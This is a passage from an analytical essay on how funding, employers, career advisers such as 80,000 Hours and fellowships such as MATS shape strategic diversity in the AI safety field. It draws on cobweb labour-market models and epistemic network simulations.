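| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | $74 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $39 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $37 million |
| All others | $134 million |

The table understates Open Philanthropy's role, because its own annual totals add up to about $305 million. Open Philanthropy was the only funder active in almost every year, and until 2020 nearly all the recorded money came from philanthropists. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and reorganised its giving into 13 funds, each covering its own subject and open to several donors.

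Governments began to spend heavily in 2023 and account for about $339 million of the total, or 44%, but much of the British money went to the government's own taskforce, so independent organisations could not apply for all of it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still supplied about three-quarters of the philanthropic grants. Investors put another $268 million into AI safety and security companies, but they expect a financial return, which favours work that a company can sell.

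Government funders answer to politicians and may make different mistakes from philanthropists, but they can also change direction together. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's work also shifted towards the danger of autonomous cyberattacks by AI systems. An organisation that had turned to governments to avoid depending on one foundation's preferences would have had to adapt to this change instead.

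### How much of the talent works at Anthropic?

A dominant employer can reduce strategic diversity even if there are many funders. Lawrence Chan argued in April 2026 that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. He estimated that in 2024 it had employed more of that talent than any other organisation, but not a majority. He attributed the growth to Anthropic's commercial success and to departures from OpenAI, and concluded that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

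Chan did not think this was clearly bad. If the best hope is a careful company that leads the industry and uses its lead to take fewer risks, safety researchers should want to work there. But the concentration would be harmful if Anthropic was wrong about an important question, if profit or status distorted its judgement, or if it had more talented people than it could use well.

Readers objected that Chan had exaggerated Anthropic's share of the field's talent, since many safety organisations are independent of it. One reader thought his claim was plausible for technical work but false for policy, forecasting and public opinion. By McAleese's count, nearly half of the field's staff do non-technical work, so Anthropic could have a majority of the field's talent only if technical skill counted for much more than other skills. Nobody has measured skill this way, and Chan's figure is an informed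 impression.

Technical researchers have practical reasons to gather at AI companies. As one reader pointed out, many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, so researchers without access to the largest ones have a harder job. AI companies also publish some findings late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved.

When many specialists work for one employer, a single decision replaces what would have been many separate ones. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, could redirect many specialists at once without any of them copying another organisation. A large employer can preserve some variety internally, as that team did, but its managers can also end that variety at any time.

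### Will new donors judge independently?

Anthropic has also created a new group of potential donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees have become rich too, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company will match some of their donations with up to three times the amount.

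Even one per cent of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, more than all the funding in the 2026 dataset. But much of the founders' and employees' money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and most of it is not yet available. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. According to the company's filing, the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Its value also changes with the share price. Expected funding has failed to arrive before. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, launched with a pledge of about $160 million and had made only $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

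More funders would not necessarily mean more independent judgement. By the formula for correlated opinions, seven funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.75 independent ones. Doubling their number to 14 at the same correlation would raise this only to about 1.9, while reducing the correlation among the original seven to 0.2 would raise it to about 3.2.

The new donors' errors are likely to be correlated. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Campos and Schiff trace much of the field's thinking to that movement and to a few earlier groups with overlapping members and donors. They mention critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Donors with little time may also hire the same advisers. If those advisers prefer projects whose results are easy to specify in advance, the donors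 will all tend to miss the same unusual projects.

The new donors also share a financial interest. Their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, which an international halt to AI development would probably reduce. Some may support a halt anyway, but a group working towards a halt would be unwise to rely on their funding.

Private donors needn't justify an unpopular choice to a board or an employer, as professional grantmakers must, so they face less of the reputational pressure in Scharfstein and Stein's model. For example, the two donors who gave MIRI $12.9 million supported a strategy that much of the field considers hopeless. Anthropic's employees could support a wider range of strategies than the field has now if they each investigate and choose for themselves, but giving through a few shared advisers will mostly add money to the strategies those advisers already favour.

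## Do career advice and training programs amplify a change of strategy?

Career advisers and training programmes can spread a change of strategy among organisations that never copy one another. One website or course reaches thousands of newcomers, who then take jobs across the field. If most of them conclude from it that governance work is the top priority, governance groups will have many recruits to choose from and technical groups will struggle to hire, even though no director has changed plans.

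Suppose 100 newcomers a year choose between technical research and governance, and each is equally likely to pick either. If they choose independently, the number who pick governance will fall between 40 and 60 in about 96 years out of 100. Now suppose 40 of them follow the same adviser. About 70 will choose governance if the adviser recommends it, and about 30 if the adviser recommends technical research. The adviser's effect is smaller if many of the 40 would have made the same choice without the advice, or if there are too few places to train them.

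### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, developed within the effective altruism movement and for years covered problems from pandemics and nuclear war to factory farming. In March 2025, it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. People who started soon could still influence the laws and norms for AI, which governments had not yet settled. 80,000 Hours also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside everything else.

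The change was smaller than it looked. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in it. The podcast and website had to change more because they had covered many subjects. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles and recordings online, went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide, and continued to list jobs in other areas, though with a higher bar. Biosecurity stayed in scope where it overlaps with AI. 80,000 Hours gave up nearly all new research on other careers and some of its work on building the effective altruism community, and it pointed to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers that could serve the people it no longer would.

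This pivot brought more people towards AI without telling them which kind of AI work to do, so it did not necessarily reduce strategic diversity within the AI safety field. The effect depends largely on what the new material recommends. By mid-2025 the website covered a wider range of dangers than before, with new articles on AI-enabled seizures of power, catastrophic misuse and people gradually losing influence to AI systems. But its new video channel opened in July with a film about the *AI 2027* scenario, and the film had 5.1 million views by the organisation's September review. An adviser with an audience that large can keep a forecast in circulation after the forecaster has revised it. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved to the end of 2029 at about the time the film was released.

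80,000 Hours has since revised its own dates too, but kept the same strategy. According to a footnote in its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the page referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI "within the next decade". The staff still consider 2030 plausible, but they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and they give neither period a probability above 50%.

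A low switching threshold could explain this. If an organisation thinks it would gain nine times as much from being ready for early AGI as it would lose from preparing needlessly, it should switch at a probability of only 10%. A fall from 35% to 25% would then make no difference. 80,000 Hours has published no such figures, but it warned in the original announcement that it would need fairly strong grounds to change its overall approach again. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still describes itself as neutral between causes and says it would change course if it no longer thought advanced AI was the most pressing problem.

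### The objections and the way back

One reader of the announcement was excited by the new direction but sad to lose the old organisation. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a general career service with a trusted name and a high search ranking, and smaller projects could not replace it quickly. The reader wanted it to keep at least a lean version of that service and launch the AI work under another name. The reader argued that even someone who expects AGI in five years needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, and that some of those specialists will never be convinced about AI timelines.

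80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. Its immediate problem was how to use its existing staff and website, which did not convey the urgency its staff felt about AI. It accepted that it might reach fewer of its traditional users, but thought that without a change it would miss new audiences and fail to be honest about its views. Another commenter also raised honesty, arguing that influential people in effective altruism had long favoured AI and that young people could judge open advocacy more easily than a quiet preference.

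The reply is convincing about honesty but doesn't solve the problem of replacement. A student who used 80,000 Hours' material to introduce newcomers to effective altruism complained that the organisation had given no warning, so groups like Probably Good had no time to prepare. The student also listed other organisations that had recently changed course, including BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and had moved from biosecurity towards AI. If several advisers narrow their advice within a short period, a newcomer can't easily get a second opinion from someone who reads the evidence differently.

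Another reader proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to conditions for returning to its broader work, such as yearly investment in AI falling below a stated sum or AI models failing to reach a stated score on some test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. The reader wanted those signs to be specific and public, so that people who cared about other causes could see that the change was reversible.

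Whether such a promise takes effect depends heavily on the condition chosen. A promise tied to the staff's own timelines might have come close to taking effect in early 2026, shortly before the wave of shorter forecasts that Wiblin describes. A promise tied to investment or test scores would not have been affected by that swing in opinion, since both kept rising. In either case, 80,000 Hours can change its advice more easily than people who have already taken it can change their plans. It can rewrite a web page in a week, but a student who chose a two-year degree because of the old page will graduate into a job market that may have changed.

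### How much influence does 80,000 Hours have?

80,000 Hours has a large audience. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 6.6 million website visits in 2024, about 375,000 hours of podcast listening and 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of the year (80,000 Hours, 2025). Applications for individual advice rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, when advisers held 1,317 calls. People who had a call rated its usefulness 6.03 out of 7 on average.

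These figures measure attention, which can grow without much effect on careers. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on advertisements and sponsored videos. Its newsletter list doubled between 2022 and 2024, but an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were an expensive way to find the most promising users. The organisation planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

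Job placements are better evidence. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a position in 2024 through its job board, and thought the true number could be up to three times higher. These positions include volunteer projects and grants, and they cover every cause on the board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of 2025 describes questions it put to 91 organisations. At the 45 that gave usable answers about their candidates, about 20.8% of the top candidates came through the job board. If that is typical, one editorial team's decisions about which jobs to feature affect about a fifth of the strongest applicants at dozens of employers. But satisfied employers may have been more willing to answer, and a strong candidate who found a job on the board might otherwise have found it elsewhere.

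The headhunting service has the clearest evidence that it changed who got a job. It sends employers lists of possible candidates, and since 2023 it had run 491 searches and learned of 24 appointments that its work had influenced. In 15 of these, the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by any other route. This comes close to showing that the service caused those appointments, although the numbers are small and 80,000 Hours judged the cases itself. The service's reach is also limited, as 80,000 Hours said in an August 2026 recruitment notice that about half the people eventually hired for roles it searched for had never been in its database.

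Surveys suggest a much larger influence. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Only personal connections scored higher on the second question. These figures are self-reported and come only from people who did get involved, so they don't show how many would have joined anyway after reading a different website.

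A stronger test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted for an advising call with those who were narrowly rejected. 80,000 Hours turns down several thousand applicants a year, so both groups would be large enough to compare. Even without this test, it is reasonable to believe that 80,000 Hours has steered at least dozens of people into jobs. It is plausible but unproven that it shifted the field's strategy.

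### How MATS chooses what newcomers study

MATS, the research fellowship in which Neel Nanda supervised some of the work on sparse autoencoders, has a more direct effect on what newcomers do. It pairs them with experienced researchers for about three months, and many then continue for another six to twelve. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years.

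MATS's intake is large relative to the field. MATS compared its 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 with about 500 technical researchers in the whole field. By summer 2026 it was making about 120 offers for each cohort, and it has moved to three cohorts a year. At that rate, it would train about 360 people a year, more than half as many as the 600 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025, though some of the fellows work on policy.

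Mentors largely determine the research topics at MATS. The program chooses mentors first, and they then choose fellows to suit their own projects, so most of the cohort's research agenda is set before anyone reads the fellows' applications. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors requested a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for only 80, so it had to decide which lines of research would get new people. Twelve advisers from AI companies, research nonprofits, policy groups and funders rated the prospective mentors, usually with four advisers rating each one. MATS accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisers shared biases.

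In its account of the 2023–24 winter programme, MATS described its choice of mentors as a portfolio of bets that should still be useful if some lines of research failed. It also warned that having too many mentors with the same style could accidentally steer the whole field.

Nanda's career is a clear example of how advice can lead to mentoring and then influence strategy. 80,000 Hours lists him among its published stories of people who changed their career plans. He went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind and to mentor at MATS, and one of his fellows there, Joshua Engels, later helped him argue for DeepMind's change of direction. One career change can affect many people's work this way, but one case is not enough to tell how often advice has this result.

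### Do the fellows stay in the field?

MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a start-up that is still active. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. That survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the former fellows who were eligible.

People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if every former fellow who did not reply had left alignment research, to 90%, if they had all stayed. MATS also analysed a 2025 survey with 123 replies, and warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

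Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would overstate what MATS caused, because many fellows were already heading into alignment work. Without the programme, 24% said they expected they would have spent the winter of 2023–24 doing alignment research alone, and 13% doing it with another mentor. Some might have given up later. In the 2025 survey, though, former fellows did credit MATS with specific help, most often better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

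MATS probably affects which topic people study more than whether they enter the field. Someone determined to work on AI safety would have found another way in, but might have worked on a different topic. One former fellow said in the 2024 survey that they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether that had been a good thing.

### Did MATS resist a fashion or follow a new one?

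For its winter 2025 cohort (January to March), MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research and increased the shares of two other areas, evaluations and oversight and control. Oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, and control research looks for safeguards that work even if an AI system tries to get around them. Interpretability mentors made up a smaller share of the mentors MATS accepted than of those who applied, while mentors in the other two areas made up a larger share.

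The shares in earlier cohorts give context for that decision. The summer 2023 figures come from MATS's account of that summer's programme, and the figures for the next two cohorts come from a comment in which MATS answered a question about its plans.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, final projects | 20% (mechanistic only) | 33% | – |
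| Winter 2023–24, fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |

Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, featured in about a fifth of the projects in summer 2023 and in 37% of the talks the following winter. Projects and talks are not quite the same measure, but interpretability's share seems to have risen sharply in half a year, while the share for evaluations fell by almost half. The later cut to interpretability therefore partly reversed that rise.

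The timing suggests that MATS was resisting a trend. It announced before its summer 2024 programme that it wanted less interpretability, well before DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Interpretability was also still the most popular topic among both mentor and fellow applicants, so a programme that simply followed demand would have offered more of it.

However, MATS moved towards work that was gaining support elsewhere. New groups such as METR and Apollo Research needed people who could test models. Evaluations and improvised methods of control were also central to the plan that Chan says much of the community shared in mid-2024. In the discussion of its plans, MATS described control as a vital and growing part of its strategy, and noted that control had won support among leading researchers. The advisers who helped choose the winter 2025 mentors came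 from the same community.

MATS seems to have both slowed the rush into interpretability and added people to a newer consensus. The planned summer 2024 cohort was still slightly more varied than the one before. Two fellows picked at random would have had a 22% chance of sharing one of the table's three areas, compared with 25% the previous winter. But evaluations and control both help mainly if AI companies act on what researchers find, so strategic diversity grew less than the variety of topics did.

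MATS was much slower to move into governance. A commenter who worked on AI policy complained that it lagged behind the rest of the field, citing the ERA fellowship's plan to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance, including technical governance. The commenter also rejected the defence that fellows preferred technical work, because MATS had selected both the fellows and the mentors who shaped their interests. MATS replied that it had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, but only one wanted to mentor. It later approached 25, of whom seven were interested, and had four governance mentors for summer 2024. It thought other fellowships were already using most of the available people.

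A shortage of mentors can therefore slow the field's response to a new strategy, whether the strategy is good or bad, because a programme can't train many people in a subject until enough experienced people work on it. But once a popular subject has produced many experienced researchers, they become a large supply of mentors for the next cohort, and the subject can keep growing after the reasons for it have weakened.

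### The cobweb model and the cost of delay

Training takes time, so a programme that responds to today's shortage supplies people for a later job market. This delay can cause swings between shortage and surplus, which economists describe with the cobweb model. The model was first used to explain farm prices. When the price of pigs is high, farmers all breed more of them. The price falls when those pigs reach market together, and the farmers then breed too few.

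The labour economist Richard Freeman applied this idea to American physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) and to engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). High starting salaries attract students to engineering. These students graduate together about four years later, which pushes starting salaries down. The next students then choose other subjects, which creates a new shortage.

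Whether these swings die out depends on how much salaries respond to the number of graduates and how much students respond to salaries. Suppose each extra graduate lowers the starting salary by b, and each unit of lost salary deters d students. A surplus of g graduates then leads to a shortage of b × d × g four years later. If b × d is 0.5, a surplus of 1,000 becomes a shortage of 500, then a surplus of 250, and the swings shrink toward zero. If b × d is greater than 1, each swing is larger than the last.

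The model assumes that students judge a career by today's salaries and ignore how many others are doing the same. Ryoo and Rosen disputed this in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), finding that engineering students' choices were more consistent with a forward-looking view. The size of the swings therefore depends on how well newcomers can anticipate future conditions, which advisers can influence.

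In AI safety, an adviser's list of shortages may influence career choices more than salaries do. Suppose the field wants 100 specialists in some kind of evaluation and has 40. Training takes two years, nobody leaves, and each year programmes admit as many people as the field lacks, ignoring those already in training. The table compares this rule with one that counts them.

| Start of year | Specialists, counting only the visible gap | New trainees | Specialists, also counting trainees | New trainees |
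|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the field still has only 40 specialists after a year, so the shortage appears unchanged and programmes admit another 60 people. The number of specialists reaches 100 in year two, which looks like a success, but rises to 160 in year three, 60 too many. Under the second rule, programmes subtract the 60 people in training from the gap in year one and admit nobody, so the number reaches 100 in year two and stays there.

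The overshoot grows with the length of training. If training took one year there would be none, and if it took three the field would end up with 220 specialists. A short fellowship is therefore less likely to cause an overshoot than a doctorate. But a MATS fellow who takes the longest extension spends about 15 months in the programme, and a new cohort starts every four months, so three more cohorts can start before the first has completely finished.

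Counting trainees works only if each programme also counts the others' trainees. Suppose three programmes each see a gap of 60 specialists, admit 60 people and count only their own trainees. The field will have 220 specialists in year two, even though each programme followed the better rule. MATS showed some awareness of this problem when it considered how many governance researchers other fellowships were training, and said it would try to support many of ERA's mentors if that fellowship disappeared.

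Counting trainees does not correct a mistaken forecast of what the field will need. If AI systems learned to do most evaluation work and only 50 specialists were needed by year two, programmes would have trained too many under either rule. Programmes that had relied on the same adviser's forecast would all have made the same mistake.

People now seem to want to enter the field faster than it creates positions. MATS had 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 programme and about 2,200 for summer 2026. By mid-2025 the number of suitable jobs had become the main limit on 80,000 Hours' headhunting, and later that year employers told the organisation that its job board was sending them more weak candidates than before. The surplus may therefore consist more of rejected applicants than of unemployed specialists. These figures cover the whole field, so a particular specialty could still have a shortage.

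### Advice and selection by AI

AI assistants could give many newcomers the same advice. 80,000 Hours now counts the language models its readers use as part of its target audience, so its views may reach people who never visit its website. By the end of 2025 it was also testing an assistant called AdvisorBot, which helps people prepare for advising calls and explore jobs. Kohli found that language models can share errors, but that experiment involved sorting pairs of sentences, so it can't show how similar their career advice would be. Assistants that know each person's skills and circumstances might give more varied advice than an article written for everyone.

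AI already helps decide who enters the field. For summer 2026, MATS centralised the early stages of its selection process, which had previously relied on separate reviews by each group of mentors. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short and then graded the rest. In the main technical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the mark for research skills by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. An applicant marked 80 out of 100 in every category would score 80 overall with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. About 600 people went on to the mentors, who made the final choice.

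This rule makes sense for finding people who can contribute quickly to current projects. But it disadvantages physicists or lawyers who might question the assumptions behind those projects, and a mentor who would have welcomed such applicants may never see their applications.

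## Does a field learn more when its members keep working on different approaches?

A field that stops working on a strategy also stops learning about it. If a good strategy got poor results by chance, nobody will find out that it was good. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) shows that this can happen even to people who share all their evidence and reason well. In an informational cascade, by contrast, people go wrong because they see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them.

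Zollman begins with four medical researchers who are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that a new treatment is better than an old one. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The other two refine the old treatment, which doctors already understand well, and their work produces no evidence about the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better. Each test of it then has a 60% chance of a favourable result, compared with 40% if it were worse, so an unfavourable result multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. There is a 16% chance that both tests go badly, in which case all four researchers multiply their odds by two-thirds twice. The most optimistic researcher's confidence falls from 66% to 46%, and the others' falls to 32% or less. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and they never discover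 their mistake.

If the optimist had not heard about the other bad result, their confidence would have fallen only to about 56%. They would have run another test, with a 60% chance of a favourable result.

The 16% covers only the first round. If the example continues, researchers who share everything all give up as soon as unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the two testers have no contact, one gives up when unfavourable results lead by one (a 67% chance) and the optimist gives up when they lead by two (44%). The chance that both give up is only 30%, and a tester who never gives up will eventually have enough evidence to convince the others. Stubbornness helps even more, because if the optimist starts at 90% confidence, the research stops only when unfavourable results lead by six.

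These protections have a drawback if the new treatment is actually worse. The last column of the table gives the average number of tests the researchers would then run before they all gave up.

| How the researchers work | Chance of losing a better treatment | Tests spent on a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| They share every result | 44% | 10 |
| The two testers have no contact | 30% | 15 |
| They share every result, but the optimist starts at 90% | 9% | 30 |

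Philosophers of science use the term "transient diversity" for a useful middle course in which a community tests several approaches long enough to find the best one, then settles on it.

### Faster or more reliable

Zollman's main results come from computer simulations of a harder problem. The old method works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random levels of confidence. In each round, they all apply the method they favour 1,000 times, look at their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their confidence by Bayes' rule. If a test of the new method has s successes in n attempts, the odds that it is better are multiplied by

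(0.501/0.499)^(2s − n)

The average test has 501 successes, which raises the odds by less than 1%. Chance typically adds or removes about 16 successes, which shifts the odds by about 13%, so 46% of tests of the better method make it look worse. A run fails when everyone has returned to the old method and succeeds when everyone is more than 99.99% confident in the new one.

Zollman compared three networks, with 10,000 runs for each size. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central researcher who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers in the ring found the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, but those in the complete network were by far the fastest when they succeeded. Across all possible networks of six researchers, the chance of success ranged from roughly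 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

The number of links predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. An unusually well-connected member affected success only through the links that member added. In the cascade model, by contrast, a respected leader who goes first does special harm.

Links between members do harm in two ways. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in the complete network of six as in the most reliable one. The complete network was also almost three times as likely to end up with nobody testing the new method, because its members had seen more of the same evidence and held less extreme views. If the old method is better, every network ends up using it, and links only speed this up.

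### What happened with stomach ulcers?

The standard historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that one such bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. In the usual account, which Zollman adopted in 2010, Palmer's study convinced almost everyone to drop the bacterial theory, and research went in the wrong direction for about three decades. If fewer people had read the study, some might have kept looking for a bacterial cause.

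Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a related term. Their search covered one database and could not detect unpublished work, but the difference is too large for a few missing papers to explain.

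Researchers had other reasons to look for causes other than bacteria. Early supporters of the bacterial theory had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had found they could treat ulcers by cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid. A wave of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War seemed to point to stress.

Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a wide readership would have been harmful, since more readers would have made it more likely that someone spotted an error. An earlier paper, which Palmer cited, had already warned about the staining method. Radomski and colleagues argue that similar historical examples are hard to find, because the premature rejection of a good theory usually leads to a controversy in which some researchers keep defending it.

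The ulcer case is therefore weak evidence that scientists should communicate less. It is better evidence about model error, because doctors had some of the relevant evidence and explained it away. Researchers reported bacteria in stomachs before and after Palmer's study, but most considered them accidental or a consequence of the ulcer. Zollman's simulated researchers would have recovered if such evidence had reached them, because they always interpret results correctly.

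### How common is the effect?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 attempts per test, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more.

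The evidence is much clearer at 52.5%. Only about 5% of tests make the better method look worse, and an average test multiplies the odds that it is better by about 150, so even a complete network is very unlikely to make a lasting mistake.

The advantage of fewer links also shrinks as communities grow. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only when the methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers and each test produces little data. They found no setting in this model where the ring was less reliable, but many where it was slower for no benefit.

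In a 2016 draft with the same title, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Their published version is milder, but they still note that it would be odd to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. They prefer instead to have researchers who are stubborn or who deliberately explore, and higher standards of evidence for rejecting a theory.

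A model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option they consider worse, supports the case for exploration. Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran it and found that the ring network did better than the complete network when researchers explored 5% of the time, but worse when they explored 35% of the time. The differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. Sharing results does harm in these models mainly because everyone acts on the same conclusion, so a community that keeps some people exploring can share its results safely.

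### Is AI safety strategy a hard enough problem?

Choosing a strategy for AI safety looks like the hard kind of learning problem. The field has more than a hundred organisations, but often only a few of them pursue the same strategy, and they rarely get clear results. A policy group may work for years on a law that fails because an election changed the government. Even if one strategy is far better than another, the field will find them as hard to tell apart as success rates of 50.1% and 49.9% if their visible results are similar.

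Narrower technical questions can be much easier to answer. Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes and got a clear answer within one set of experiments. Teams have little reason to hold back results this clear, which are more likely to correct a mistake than to spread one.

Even for the hard questions, the field probably doesn't have time to benefit from sparse communication. The simulated networks of six needed at least 200 rounds on average, which would take at least 50 years if organisations reconsidered their strategies every three months. But a field can lose its last researchers on a good strategy within a year or two. The models therefore give better support for keeping somebody at work on each serious option than for keeping organisations apart.

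How much the field loses by abandoning a strategy depends on whether it can still get the relevant evidence. AI companies keep releasing models, so safety organisations get evidence about timelines whatever they work on. An organisation that drops long-term research because it expects AGI in three years can wait and see whether that forecast was wrong. But evidence about whether the research would have worked comes mostly from doing it.

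An abandoned research programme will produce no results whether it was promising or hopeless, so the lack of results is not evidence against it. MIRI judged in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, based on evidence from the years when people were working on it. The lack of results since then adds almost nothing to that evidence. A director who counts each year without staff as another failure will grow more confident that the programme was hopeless without having learned anything new about it.

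A field can sometimes learn about a strategy its members have stopped working on. Work on one strategy can produce evidence about another, as when tests of a company's AI models reveal whether an alignment technique is working. New computing power or a new kind of model can also change an old strategy's prospects. But somebody has to notice the connection, which is less likely once the people who understood the old strategy have switched to other work.

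### What happens when real people solve problems?

*Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks and group thinking, describes a test of partial separation by Derex and Boyd (2016). Groups of six people tried to invent chemical compounds in a virtual laboratory. In some groups, all six people worked together throughout. Others split into three pairs that swapped members twice, and these groups reached more advanced inventions.

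Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, explain that groups that explored too little at the start did worse on the task because they lost options they would need later. The fully connected groups failed to discover the most advanced technologies. The pairs were never completely isolated. They followed different paths, and the swaps let them combine what they had found.

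Mason and Watts (2012) reached the opposite conclusion from an experiment in which, according to Wu and O'Connor, poorly connected groups generally did worse. Results might depend on how hard the search is, since less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches in an earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone.

The type of task probably matters as much as its difficulty. Keeping groups separate should help most when early choices rule out later ones and when the groups can combine what they discover. AI safety has both features to some degree. A research team is hard to rebuild once it has dispersed, and an international limit on AI development would need technical ways to check that countries were complying. But the groups in these experiments were small and could see how well their solutions worked, whereas organisations choosing a strategy usually can't.

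### Copying a better approach instead of the best

People can also preserve variety by being less selective about whom they copy. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulates communities of 100 researchers searching for good research approaches. Each approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are more than a million combinations. The value of each choice depends on some of the others, so a researcher can reach an approach that no single change would improve, even though a very different one would be much better.

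Most of the time, Wu's researchers change one choice and keep the change if it helps. At regular intervals, they also look at their contacts' approaches. In one community, they all copy the best approach they can see, while in the other, each copies a randomly chosen contact whose approach is better than their own.

The community that copies the best approach does better at first and converges sooner. The other community does better in the end, because its members spread over several good approaches and improve each one before they converge. This result held for every combination of settings in which researchers copied in only some rounds. It was less reliable when they copied in every round, because they had little time to improve one approach before moving to another.

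This method works even when communication is frequent. As Wu added links, the final score of the community that copied the best approach dropped considerably, while the other community's stayed high. An AI safety organisation could apply the same idea by switching to any strategy that is better than its current one and suits its staff, instead of the one with the most support.

However, individuals have little reason to behave this way. In a mixed community, researchers who copied the best approach gained more in the early rounds and still benefited later from the others' exploration. Everyone in the model can also see exactly how good each approach is. A director comparing a treaty campaign with interpretability research cannot, and may mistake a fashionable strategy for a better one.

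### Do different standards help?

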